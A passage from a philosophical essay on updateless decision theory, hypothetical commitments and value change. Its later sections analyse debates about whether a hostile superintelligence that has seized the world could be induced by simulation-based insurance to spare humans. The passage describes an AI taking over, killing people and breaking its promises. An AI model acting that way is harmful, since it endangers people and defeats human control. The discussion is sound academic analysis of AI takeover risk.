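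Pettigrew faces a similar problem about people whose values change during their lives. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to charity. He wants to do so now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. He devotes the second part of the book to choosing the weights, and he also has to ask whether the utilities are comparable at all. But Fernando expects to become the man with the later preference, and he may already care what happens to that man.

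Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, is deciding whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. She knows that police work would probably lead her to value conformity more than she does now, and that she would then be content with the job. It makes sense for her to consider this possible future self before she decides. But if she chooses conservation, that future self will never exist, and it would be strange for her to spend part of each week following unnecessary rules for the sake of the police officer she might have become.

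## Whether a commitment never made can bind

Suppose we had settled how far back to go and how to weigh the values we found there, and suppose the soul would have accepted the predictor's offer of ten puppies after tails in return for one rainbow after heads. The rainbow-valuer could still reply that it isn't that soul and never agreed to anything.

In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1973) raises a similar objection to John Rawls. He grants that people who didn't know who they were would choose Rawls's principles of justice, but asks why this should matter to people who do know. If they had really signed a contract, they would have a reason to keep it, even if some of them had misjudged their interests, but Dworkin argues that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

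In one of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player might say, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it before the game." Dworkin thinks the player is only pointing out that throwing the hand in is fair. Its fairness is the reason to do it, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. Sometimes an imaginary agreement doesn't even show that a proposal is fair. The second player can reply that he was lucky nobody asked, if he would have agreed only because he was desperate to play.

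Another example is closer to the predictor's offer. On Monday, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday, he learns that it is valuable. A court shouldn't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The sale would have been in what Dworkin calls his antecedent interest on Monday, meaning that it was a good deal given what he knew. But antecedent interests change as people learn more. A bet on a horse may be sensible before the race but foolish at the same odds after the horse stumbles at the first turn.

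The rainbow-valuer seems to be in the owner's position on Wednesday, since it already knows that the coin landed heads. The one important difference is that nothing the owner received on Monday depended on what he would do on Wednesday, whereas the puppies after tails depended on what the agent would do after heads. Defenders of updateless choice rely on this kind of dependence, which Dworkin's examples leave out. But the rainbow-valuer doesn't care about the puppies, so it is hard to see how the dependence could give it a reason.

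Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether the man would agree to a transfusion if he were awake. If he would, that helps justify the transfusion because it shows what he wanted at the time. But the soul's answer doesn't show anything the rainbow-valuer has ever wanted.

Rawls's own reply, which Dworkin quotes, was that we should take an interest in the original position because we already accept the conditions built into it, or could come to accept them after reflection. Somebody who thinks that nobody should gain from the luck of a coin toss can use a veil of ignorance to work out what follows. Dworkin need not object to that, and Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that Dworkin used hypothetical reasoning in his own theory of justice. But the rainbow-valuer has no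 such view about luck, so it can't use the veil in this way.

### Eccentric Ed

Dworkin asked what it is fair to enforce, whereas the claim here is that the rainbow-valuer has reason to give up its rainbow voluntarily, because it would have been rational to commit itself to doing so. Joe Carlsmith tests claims of this kind in an essay on Gauthier.

Eccentric Ed offers you $10 million to press a button that will give you, for the next four hours, a disposition to tear out a handful of your hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!" You press it and collect the money. Your roommate then makes a breakthrough on her jigsaw puzzle and shouts "Eureka!" It was clearly rational to press the button, but Carlsmith is inclined to say that it isn't rational to tear out your hair. Ed paid you for pressing the button, and the payment didn't depend on a prediction about what you would do afterwards.

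Now suppose that you foolishly turned Ed down. You are at home without the $10 million, and your roommate shouts "Eureka!" It would be absurd to tear out your hair because you should have pressed a button that you didn't press. It would be even more absurd if you had never met Ed, yet there is always some possible situation in which he would have made you the offer. Carlsmith uses these cases against what he calls Principle P:

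If it would be rational in some situation X to acquire a disposition to do A in situation Y, then it is rational to do A in Y.

The principle fails because it applies even if you were never in situation X and never acquired the disposition. It also gives contradictory advice, since we can imagine a rival of Ed's who pays people to become disposed never to tear out their hair.

Gauthier therefore needs a better principle, because he asks people to follow terms they would have reached in a negotiation that never took place. In 2013 he replied that we can't hold the negotiation, and that following its terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith finds this appealing as a political ideal. But an agent that cares only about paperclips needn't care whether society resembles a voluntary association, and Gauthier set out to give reasons to agents like that. The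 reply helps the puppy-valuer even less, because the coin could never have produced a society containing both agents.

Updateless choice is less permissive than Principle P because it weights each possible situation by its prior probability. Suppose a different Ed would pay $10 million to anyone he predicts will tear out their hair on hearing "Eureka!", and your prior chance of meeting him is one in a trillion. The policy of tearing out your hair has an expected gain of a thousandth of a cent, so you shouldn't adopt it. But if your prior chance had been one in a thousand, the expected gain would be $10,000, and you might have to tear out your hair even after learning that there is no such Ed. Weighting by the prior can rule out silly commitments, but someone who doubts that hypothetical commitments are binding will also doubt that this prior is.

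### Taking a certain loss

The hitchhiker who pays violates William MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which forbids following a prior once you are certain what each option will bring. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) illustrates the principle with a case involving a bomb.

You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which you would take. She predicted that you would take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left one, and she told you so in a note. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict what you do again. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, and MacAskill considers this worse than anything causal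 or evidential decision theory recommends.

Abram Demski replied that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge policies by the probabilities in that account. Suppose the simulated version of you also sees a bomb in the left box. If your policy is to take the left box even then, the predictor will almost certainly leave it empty and you will save $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. Another reader noticed that the recommendation changes if the simulated version sees no bomb. You can then plan to take the left box only when it is empty. If you see a bomb, the predictor has made a mistake, and even an updateless agent pays the $100.

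Defenders of updateless choice argue that people who follow Guaranteed Payoffs do worse on average. One of them gives a version of the counterfactual mugging in which a predictor bets her $2 against your $1 on a fair coin, and pays only if she predicts that you would have paid after losing. Followers of Guaranteed Payoffs wouldn't pay after a loss, so she never pays them and they gain nothing. People who would pay gain an average of 50 cents per bet.

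MacAskill can accept these sums because he distinguishes the best act from the best sort of person to be. He thinks it may be best to be someone who pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, even though paying is the wrong act once you have reached the city. He adds that different decision theories do best in different worlds. For example, he would hope that his child adopted another theory if people burned functional decision theorists at the stake.

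The discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) contains a similar example, in which a government tortures everyone who believes the theory. A defender answered that we could invent such a government for any theory, so we should limit comparisons to "fair" problems, where only agents' behavior matters. This restriction is reasonable, but MacAskill notes that Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't define exactly which problems are fair.

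### What Eve would have bound herself to do

Following a policy can work out better than making a series of individually sensible choices, even when nobody is predicting those choices. Meacham discusses a case in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, and each later piece is half the size of the one before. She values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1 unit to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave Eden and lose 10 units. One extra piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so she is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have nearly the whole apple and could stay in Eden.

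Meacham objects that blaming this result on Eve's inability to bind herself amounts to telling her that she would be fine in a different situation. He constructs a rule, "cohesive decision theory", under which she should do what she would have bound herself to do. A strategy specifies an act for every decision an agent might face. Its cohesive expected utility is

the sum, over all possible worlds, of (initial probability of that world given the strategy) × (initial utility of that world).

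The agent should perform whichever act the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. It needs no unusual willpower or prior plan to do so.

Several people asked Meacham why anyone should act on their initial beliefs when they now know more. He answers that the strategy already takes new information into account, because it prescribes different acts for different states of belief. If the critics mean that only acts with the highest expected utility by one's current beliefs are reasonable, they are assuming the theory he rejects. He thinks we should accept a version of the rule to the extent that it gives the right verdicts about cases. This is fair, but support for the rule then depends on those verdicts, and he admits that some are odd. For example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule prescribes going, even though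 she expects that she would start drinking there.

### Better by whose measure?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz puts Meacham's theory in the same family as functional decision theory. These theories recommend the acts that agents who do well are disposed to choose. They therefore need a way to measure how well agents do, which is difficult when the agents have different values.

MacAskill gives an everyday example. My prior was that I prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both I prefer hummus. If the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility by my prior, I should apparently eat avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by that prior is to eat whichever I turn out to like, so I should eat hummus. This answers the objection because I wanted a sandwich I would enjoy all along, and I learned which one that was by tasting both. The rainbow-valuer, by contrast,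 never had such a general aim.

Meacham offers two versions of his rule, which recommend different actions when a person's values change. In his example, a woman at first values only the happiness of sentient beings but later values only money. The first version uses her initial utilities, so it would have her keep promoting happiness after she has stopped caring about it. The second combines her current utilities with an estimate of her initial beliefs, so it would have her collect money. A subjectivist should prefer the second version, since subjectivism holds that her reasons depend on what she values now.

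Neither version would have the rainbow-valuer accept the one-sided offer, because it has valued rainbows from the start. To make the first version recommend accepting, we would have to replace the rainbow-valuer's initial utilities with somebody else's. Meacham suggests that we could use the initial utilities of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. But then the rainbow-valuer could ask why it should serve the ideal subject's values instead of its own.

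The "do better" defence can survive some changes of values. If the hitchhiker undergoes a religious conversion during the drive and now cares only about supporting a monastery, he would rather give it the $10,000 than pay the driver. But if he were disposed to do that, the driver would have foreseen it and left him in the desert, where he could have given the monastery nothing. As long as he has some money left after paying or can still work, the ride is a gain by his new values as well as his old ones, so he does better by being someone who pays.

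The rainbow-valuer gets no such gain from the one-sided offer, so the defence gives it no reason to accept.

Before a coin toss, an agent cares about what will happen after heads and after tails. If it then updates on the result, it cares about only one of them. Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, thinks this is not so different from a change in its utility function. The other side could argue that an agent that should keep its earlier concern for both worlds should keep its earlier values too. This may be a good argument in the case of the woman who came to love money, since she once valued happiness, but it doesn't apply to the rainbow-valuer, which has no earlier values to keep.

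### Commitments fixed by a poor prior

Soto's main criticism applies to updateless agents whatever they value. They judge policies from their prior, so if they fix their commitments while the prior is poor, the commitments may be poor too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does will have to swerve if the other has visibly committed to going straight. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, before thinking much about the other. If both believe most drivers are timid, both may commit after a few seconds' thought and crash.

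Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent need not avoid learning things, because it can respond to any new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self must still decide which information its later acts should depend on. In a game of Chicken, if those acts depend on what the other driver does, the other driver can exploit this. If they don't, the agent can't avoid a crash with a driver who has already committed. No rule settles this for every prior, so updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. The same could happen to two value-updateless agents that started from different lists of possible values. Each might make sacrifices under a compromise that the other had never considered.

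One reader proposed that agents should learn from calculations but remain updateless about observations. They could then think as hard as they liked about the other driver without regretting it. Soto doubted that a sharp line separates the two kinds of information. He also doubted that every other agent would give up the advantages of ignoring some calculations.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) offers a partial solution for agents that failed to think of something when they made a commitment. In its example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who moves first and can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal driver will swerve if he foresees that she will go straight whatever he does, so she commits to going straight. It has never occurred to her that some drivers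 are crazy and always go straight. Then the other driver goes straight, and she realizes for the first time that he might be one of them.

If Alice is "closed-minded", she ignores the new possibility and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks how likely she should have thought crazy drivers were before the game began. Suppose her answer is one half. Under this revised prior, always going straight is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (−10) = −5, while swerving when the other driver goes straight is worth −1, so she swerves. She would do the same for any revised prior above one tenth. She is still updateless, because she has only corrected her prior to include a possibility she had overlooked, without treating the other driver's move as evidence that he is crazy.

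Her open-mindedness lets others exploit her. A normal driver who foresees this can go straight on purpose to make her think of crazy drivers. She will then swerve and get −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also consider a version in which she sticks to her original plan whenever revising it would expose her to this trick. They prefer to let her be exploited sometimes, because the original plan is a mistake according to her improved prior. That seems right, since otherwise she would risk her life for a plan she now thinks she should never have made.

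Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. If the rainbow-valuer had never thought of predictors who reward one possible agent for what another would do, it could correct its prior to include them. This would change its estimate of how many rainbows each policy yields, but it wouldn't lead it to give puppies any weight. Macé and colleagues also note that an agent might want to become closed-minded if it expected open-mindedness to lead to preferences that it doesn't now endorse. The rainbow-valuer would have that worry, since it would refuse a pill that made it value puppies.

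### How much depends on the word "rational"

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement about the hitchhiker is verbal. Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays, that the hitchhiker should commit to paying if he can, and that a causal or evidential decision theorist about to meet the driver should, if possible, become someone who will pay. The remaining dispute is whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that results from a rational disposition. Carlsmith doesn't believe there are deep facts about which acts are rational, so he doesn't think much depends on the answer.

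Others don't want to give up the word "rational". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes presenting updateless theories as theories of commitment. One reader replied that rationality is a core part of our idea of what we should do. The reader argued that we shouldn't concede that we ought to force our future selves to be irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account of rationality. For somebody who believes there is a fact about what we should do, this is a substantive question.

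What to do is a substantive question on any view. Carlsmith imagines that you have a button that would destroy the world. Aliens want to conquer the world intact, and would stay away if they predicted that you would press the button when they invaded. They predict that you won't, so they invade. You would rather live under their rule than die. Carlsmith points out that leaders with nuclear weapons face the same kind of choice. Even if you knew everything about the policies you would have liked to adopt, and agreed with everyone about how to use the word "rational", you would still have to decide whether to press the button. A definition of "rational" also wouldn't settle which standpoint to judge policies from.

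The verbal diagnosis works less well for the rainbow-valuer, because the agreement Carlsmith describes doesn't extend to it. In the desert, the hitchhiker would have welcomed a bomb that made him pay, but the rainbow-valuer would never have wanted anything to make it accept the one-sided offer. If it still has reason to accept, that reason must come from the ten puppies in a world that never came about.

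## Whether it matters that the other worlds exist

An agent that cares about other worlds may still care only about those that exist. For such an agent, the strength of the case for making puppies depends on where the puppy-valuer is.

If the puppy-valuer lives on a planet too far away for any signal to reach, the argument from correlated choice applies in full. The rainbow-valuer's decision is evidence about what an actual agent does with actual materials, and if things go well, there are more rainbows. Gauthier's bargain is harder to reach at this distance, because a constrained maximizer has to judge how its partner is disposed to act and can rely only on what it knows about such agents in general.

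Branches in quantum physics are like distant places, except that physics gives each branch a weight, and less likely results occur in branches with less weight. Suppose the toss was biased, so that the puppy-valuer's branch has only a tenth of the weight of the rainbow-valuer's. With the payoffs from the two islands, the rainbow-valuer gives up 2 units at home by helping and gets 3 units in the other branch if the puppy-valuer helps too. If it cares about branches in proportion to their weight, those 3 units are worth only as much to it as 0.3 units at home, so it should keep its materials even if the puppy-valuer is certain to choose as it does.

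If the coin was an ordinary one and there is only one world, correlated choice gives the rainbow-valuer no reason to help, because there is no puppy-valuer for its choice to be evidence about. A predictor can still provide a reason by making the symmetrical offer, in which it gives the rainbow-valuer 10 rainbows if the puppy-valuer would also have agreed. The predictor can give these rainbows even though the puppy-valuer doesn't exist. But if there is no predictor, or the predictor makes only the one-sided offer, the rainbow-valuer must either care directly about puppies in the other world or have a reason to be value-updateless.

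When a digit of pi replaces the coin, the agent could in principle have worked out the result in advance. Nate Soares suggests treating the predictor's offer as a reward for making a decision that doesn't depend on the digit. The agent may know the digit as long as it doesn't use it to decide, and it should agree if the reward is worth more to it than what it could gain by using the digit. By this test, the rainbow-valuer should refuse the one-sided offer, because the reward is puppies, which it doesn't value, and using the digit saves it a rainbow.

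### Probability as a measure of care

Wei Dai has suggested a way of thinking about probability that makes it matter less whether other worlds exist. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers four things that the weights we give to possible worlds might represent. If only one world is real, they might be beliefs about which one it is. If all of them are real, they might be beliefs about which one we are in. If some worlds are more real than others, the weights might measure how real each one is. Or all possible worlds might be real, and the weights might measure how much we care about each.

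Dai mainly worries that the weights seem arbitrary. Before we have observed anything, they should reflect total ignorance, but any set of weights already contains some information. One popular method gives more weight to worlds that shorter computer programs could generate, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), David Matolcsi points out that in some contrived language, a very short program would describe our laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. Dai leans towards the fourth interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but he admits that this interpretation adds another hard problem to the many we already have about values.

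The fourth interpretation leaves the arithmetic of expected utility unchanged. We still multiply each world's weight by its utility, and ½ × 10 is 5 whether the ½ is a chance or a share of somebody's concern. This interpretation also suits updateless choice. Seeing the coin land heads should change my beliefs about how it landed, but it needn't change how much I care about what happens in the world where it landed tails.

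This helps a subjectivist to explain the disagreement about the counterfactual mugging. Let w be the weight you give to the world in which the predictor would have handed you $1 million. A policy of paying $1,000 in the other world is then worth

w × $1,000,000 − (1 − w) × $1,000,

which is positive if w is more than 1/1001. If you care only about the world you observe, w is zero and you refuse. You haven't made a mistake about the coin or about the predictor. If w is just a preference, a subjectivist has no independent standard by which to call it wrong.

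The one-sided offer brings the rainbow-valuer no rainbows, so no value of w makes it attractive. An agent that counted rainbows after heads and puppies after tails would value acceptance at 10w − (1 − w), and would accept if w were more than 1/11. To accept for this reason, the rainbow-valuer would have to care about a world that never came about and want puppies there, and it may have neither preference.

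One of Dai's readers asked why, if the weights are up to us, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes the way we want. A defender of the proposal answered that we don't in fact care only about those worlds. If you became convinced that all possible worlds were real, would you put all your money into lottery tickets? If not, you probably already care more about worlds in which most tickets lose. That seems a good answer for a subjectivist. Nothing outside me determines how much I care about each world, but I can't change how much I care at will, just as the rainbow-valuer can't decide to stop wanting rainbows.

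In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi, who doesn't believe in objective morality, turns Dai's idea into a method for making decisions. He divides his concern among many ways of weighting worlds and limits how much each can contribute to his total utility. If he gives one of them 2% of his concern, it can't supply more than 2% of that total, even if there turn out to be a hundred times as many stars as he thought.

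He gives only about 0.1% of his initial concern to weightings that favour worlds with simple mathematical laws. The rest goes to other weightings, such as those that favour the most dramatic worlds. But he still ends up acting almost entirely for worlds that run on simple laws. He has seen no dragons, and everything around him falls with the same acceleration, so he probably has little influence over the most dramatic worlds. A policy of getting a sword only after seeing dragons works well for worlds with or without dragons.

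The same reasoning limits what the puppy-valuer could gain even if the rainbow-valuer did care about the puppy-valuer's world. Caring about a world gives me a reason to act only if my actions can make a difference there. Without a predictor, nothing that would have happened after tails depends on what the rainbow-valuer does after heads.

Matolcsi worries that he could invent weights for each puzzle until he got the answer he wanted. Someone who wants the rainbow-valuer to accept the predictor's offer could do the same by choosing a suitable w and adding a concern for puppies.

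### Regret in advance

The usual objection to giving unrealized worlds no weight is that an agent who does so will disagree with its earlier self. Before the mugger tosses the coin, the agent wants to bind itself to pay if the coin lands tails, but after tails it no longer wants to pay.

Two participants argued about this in the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a 2024 post by Matolcsi. One cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to accept "diachronic norms", which require choices made at different times to fit together. The other was puzzled about why the earlier self should want to overrule the later self, which knows more about which world is real. The first replied that the two selves have different incentives, like the hitchhiker in the desert and at the ATM.

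Other people can profit from this conflict. Before the toss, an agent that cares only about the real world would pay up to $499,500 for a device that forced it to pay the mugger after tails. An updateless agent would pay the mugger without one. But buying the device doesn't make the first agent worse off in expectation than not buying it. The agent misses out on money that an updateless agent would keep, but it hasn't accepted a set of bets that is certain to lose.

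The objection is even weaker against the rainbow-valuer, which didn't exist before the toss that gave it its values. It could regret its policy in advance only about later tosses. Suppose another toss tomorrow will decide whether a machine rewrites it to value puppies, and a predictor makes the one-sided offer again. Today, the rainbow-valuer would bind itself to refuse. If the predictor instead offered 10 rainbows after heads in return for a puppy that the rewritten agent would give up after tails, the rainbow-valuer would bind the rewritten agent to agree. Both commitments would protect its current values. So even an agent that wants to avoid regret has no reason to become value-updateless.

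### Insurance against a hostile machine

The most detailed argument about helping people in other possible outcomes concerns artificial intelligence. Suppose humans build a superintelligent machine that wants only paperclips, and it takes over the world. Would it have any reason to leave some humans alive?

In 2022, Soares argued that decision theory alone gives a paperclip-making machine no reason to spare humans. Even an updateless agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. To save humans, someone would have to give the machine paperclips on the condition that it spared them.

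Matolcsi thinks that humans could pay for this themselves in the outcomes where things go well. His plan is as follows.

1. In some outcomes, humans build a machine that shares their values, and their descendants come to control a large part of the universe.
2. The descendants simulate many societies that are about to build such machines, and in some of the simulations a hostile machine takes over.
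3. If it commits itself to leaving the humans on Earth alone, and does so before it becomes intelligent enough to tell that it is in a simulation, the descendants give it 10 real planets.
4. A hostile machine that takes over in reality can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it makes the same commitment.

If the machine assigns probability p to being in a simulation, sparing the humans is worth 10p − (1 − p) planets to it, which is positive if p exceeds 1/11. The predictor's one-sided offer had the same form, with w in place of p. But the machine wants paperclips whether or not it is in a simulation, so the plan doesn't require it to set aside its values.

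The machine also doesn't have to care about worlds that don't exist, because it is unsure where it is. But if the descendants' world is the only one, nobody ever needed rescuing, and they are giving up planets for the sake of an outcome that never happened, like somebody who pays the mugger. If there are other branches or distant civilizations, real people's lives may be at stake, but the descendants' sacrifice can only be evidence of how the machines there treat those people.

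Matolcsi suspects that after a million years of safety he might not want to give up 10 planets, so he would like to commit himself now. One critic compared this to a child who "commits" to spending all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up, which he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi answered that the adult might keep the promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. The critic replied that such a sum means little to us because we soon run out of good ways to spend money, whereas future utilitarians might have an equally good use for every planet.

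In the end, Matolcsi promised only that he would support the plan if nobody discovered a serious new objection. He also said he would now describe it as insurance. Young civilizations don't know whether they will succeed in building machines that share their values, and those that succeed would rescue the others.

### How much the survivors could pay

Soares objected that the survivors might be far too poor. A 20% chance of success may only express our ignorance of which result physics has already made almost inevitable, so it doesn't imply that humans succeed in 20% of the branches that start from the present. If success took 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, successful branches would have about one part in 2⁷⁵, or 1 in 40 billion trillion, of the total weight. If the machine's utility is proportional to the matter it controls, everything the survivors own would hardly buy a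 single star from it.

Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that small accidents affect history much more than this. For example, quantum events influence which children are born. If Soares believes that his own existence lowers the risk by even one in ten billion, a small amount of quantum randomness about 35 years ago could have changed the risk by that much. By the same estimate, one extra week of his work would lower it by about one in ten trillion, which is far more than one part in 2⁷⁵.

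Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could occur fifty years earlier. He explained that he had been thinking of people who could already hear the machine's factories approaching. But he noted that although branches that separated from ours long ago contain more survivors, those survivors may care less about us, and they have many more lost populations to rescue.

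Greenblatt didn't expect humans to get half the universe. He thought a hostile machine was somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want. Soares restated the argument with some simple numbers. Suppose one in a thousand similar civilizations survives, and each survivor spends a millionth of its resources on insurance. If the machines charge a thousand times as much to cover transaction costs and rival offers, each lost civilization can still buy

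1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,

or a trillionth of a universe. That would be plenty if the machine only had to give up one planet.

But sparing the humans might also slow the machine down. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, which is 200 times as much as the insurance would provide. To make up for a year's delay on the same assumptions, each survivor would have to give up about one part in 5,000 of its resources. A civilization might well agree to that, but the amount would no longer be negligible. Matolcsi also accepts that the machine might kill many people while taking over, since 10 planets would not be worth a greater risk of losing.

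The survivors also have to know what to offer the machines. Soares pointed out that hostile machines might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or any number of other things, and that it would be hard to work out which machine had killed which civilization. Matolcsi answered that the survivors could simulate how such machines come about and fulfill a representative sample of their goals. Each machine could then expect the survivors to fulfill its goal about as often as that goal occurs among such machines.

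The two men later tried to settle their disagreement with a bet. While they were working out the terms, Matolcsi persuaded Soares that the survivors' sample needn't be so inaccurate. For example, the survivors could watch for real alien civilizations about to build hostile machines. Soares withdrew part of his argument and accepted that a "not vanishingly small" share of aliens might rescue us out of contractual obligation. He still thought it more helpful to imagine nearby aliens buying humans from the machine. They might do so for reasons of their own, so he expected the result to be strange rather than nice.

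### Whether insurers want partners who exist

In another exchange, Soares argued that competent civilizations wouldn't join an insurance scheme with incompetent ones, just as people don't want to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that they might have wanted to when they were all ten years old, before anyone had started smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people in which every child has a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. Each child could promise to give up a millionth of that fortune if they got it, in return for excellent health insurance if they didn't. This is obviously a good deal for a ten-year-old, though someone who already owns a galaxy would only lose by it.

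Soares accepted that unrealized outcomes count. He would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker because, when he imagines refusing, he imagines dying in the desert. He thinks an agent that compares outcomes correctly doesn't need to label one of them as real. He objected to the proposal because he doubted that a civilization could sensibly ignore its own competence. A remote digit of pi is easy to leave out of one's reasoning, but competence affects how well one reasons about everything, including the contract. To a competent civilization, the contract would seem to hold only if nobody examined it closely.

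A third participant answered that the well-meaning machine humans might build, rather than present-day humans, would make the deal. The machine could reason perfectly well without taking into account how likely its makers were to succeed. Other agents should therefore consider the probability, judged before anyone knew the result, that humans would build it. That probability might be 15%, even if the machine exists in hardly any branches.

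The same participant thought that buyers of insurance have a special reason to prefer partners who exist, because they want safety and a partner who never comes into existence can't rescue them. An agent that only wants more resources on average can also trade with partners who might not exist. If a possible partner has a 15% chance of existing, the agent should give up 1 unit for its sake as long as the partner, if it existed, would give back more than about 6.7 units. This reasoning requires the agent to judge the trade as it would have before learning whether the partner exists, so a plain subjectivist who already knows could still refuse.

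### Facts, values and decision theory

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, later restated Soares's side of the argument more briefly. It argues that humans couldn't punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, and that nothing would motivate it to give them a large share of the universe. Greenblatt could accept this, since he was arguing only for a tiny share.

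Matolcsi's position has changed more. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he no longer thinks probabilities usefully answer questions such as whether we are in a simulation, and would rather ask which action to choose. The machine may then have no correct value of p to compare with 1/11. Whether it spares anyone would depend on how much it cares about the planets a simulator might give it, compared with those it can already see. But he still thinks trade between worlds may matter a great deal. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he gives quite a high weight to influencing other worlds through such trade, provided they too have simple mathematical laws.

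Soares and Greenblatt disagree less about decision theory than one might expect. Both accept that an agent can have reason to give something up for the sake of an outcome it knows didn't occur. They differ on whether a civilization can set aside what it knows about its own competence. Most of their other disagreements are about facts, such as how often civilizations succeed, whether similar civilizations tend to fail together, and how many other agents are making offers to the machine. Someone who cares only about the real world rejects the premise that Soares and Greenblatt share, and a discovery about aliens could give that person a reason to give something up only if it showed that the people to be rescued exist.

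Values also affect whether the insurance is worthwhile. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. If so, the survivors might do better to keep their planets. Matolcsi agrees that his plan is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible and values each additional planet as much as the last. He supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

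The rainbow-valuer is in the utilitarian's position. Suppose it has a chance q of defeating a machine that wants paperclips, and it considers giving up 10 planets if it wins in order to keep one if it loses. The trade benefits the rainbow-valuer only if 1 − q is more than 10q, so q has to be below 1/11. If the machine gives the two outcomes the same weights, it benefits only if q is above 1/11. Changing the number of planets moves the threshold equally for both, so no number would make the trade benefit them both.
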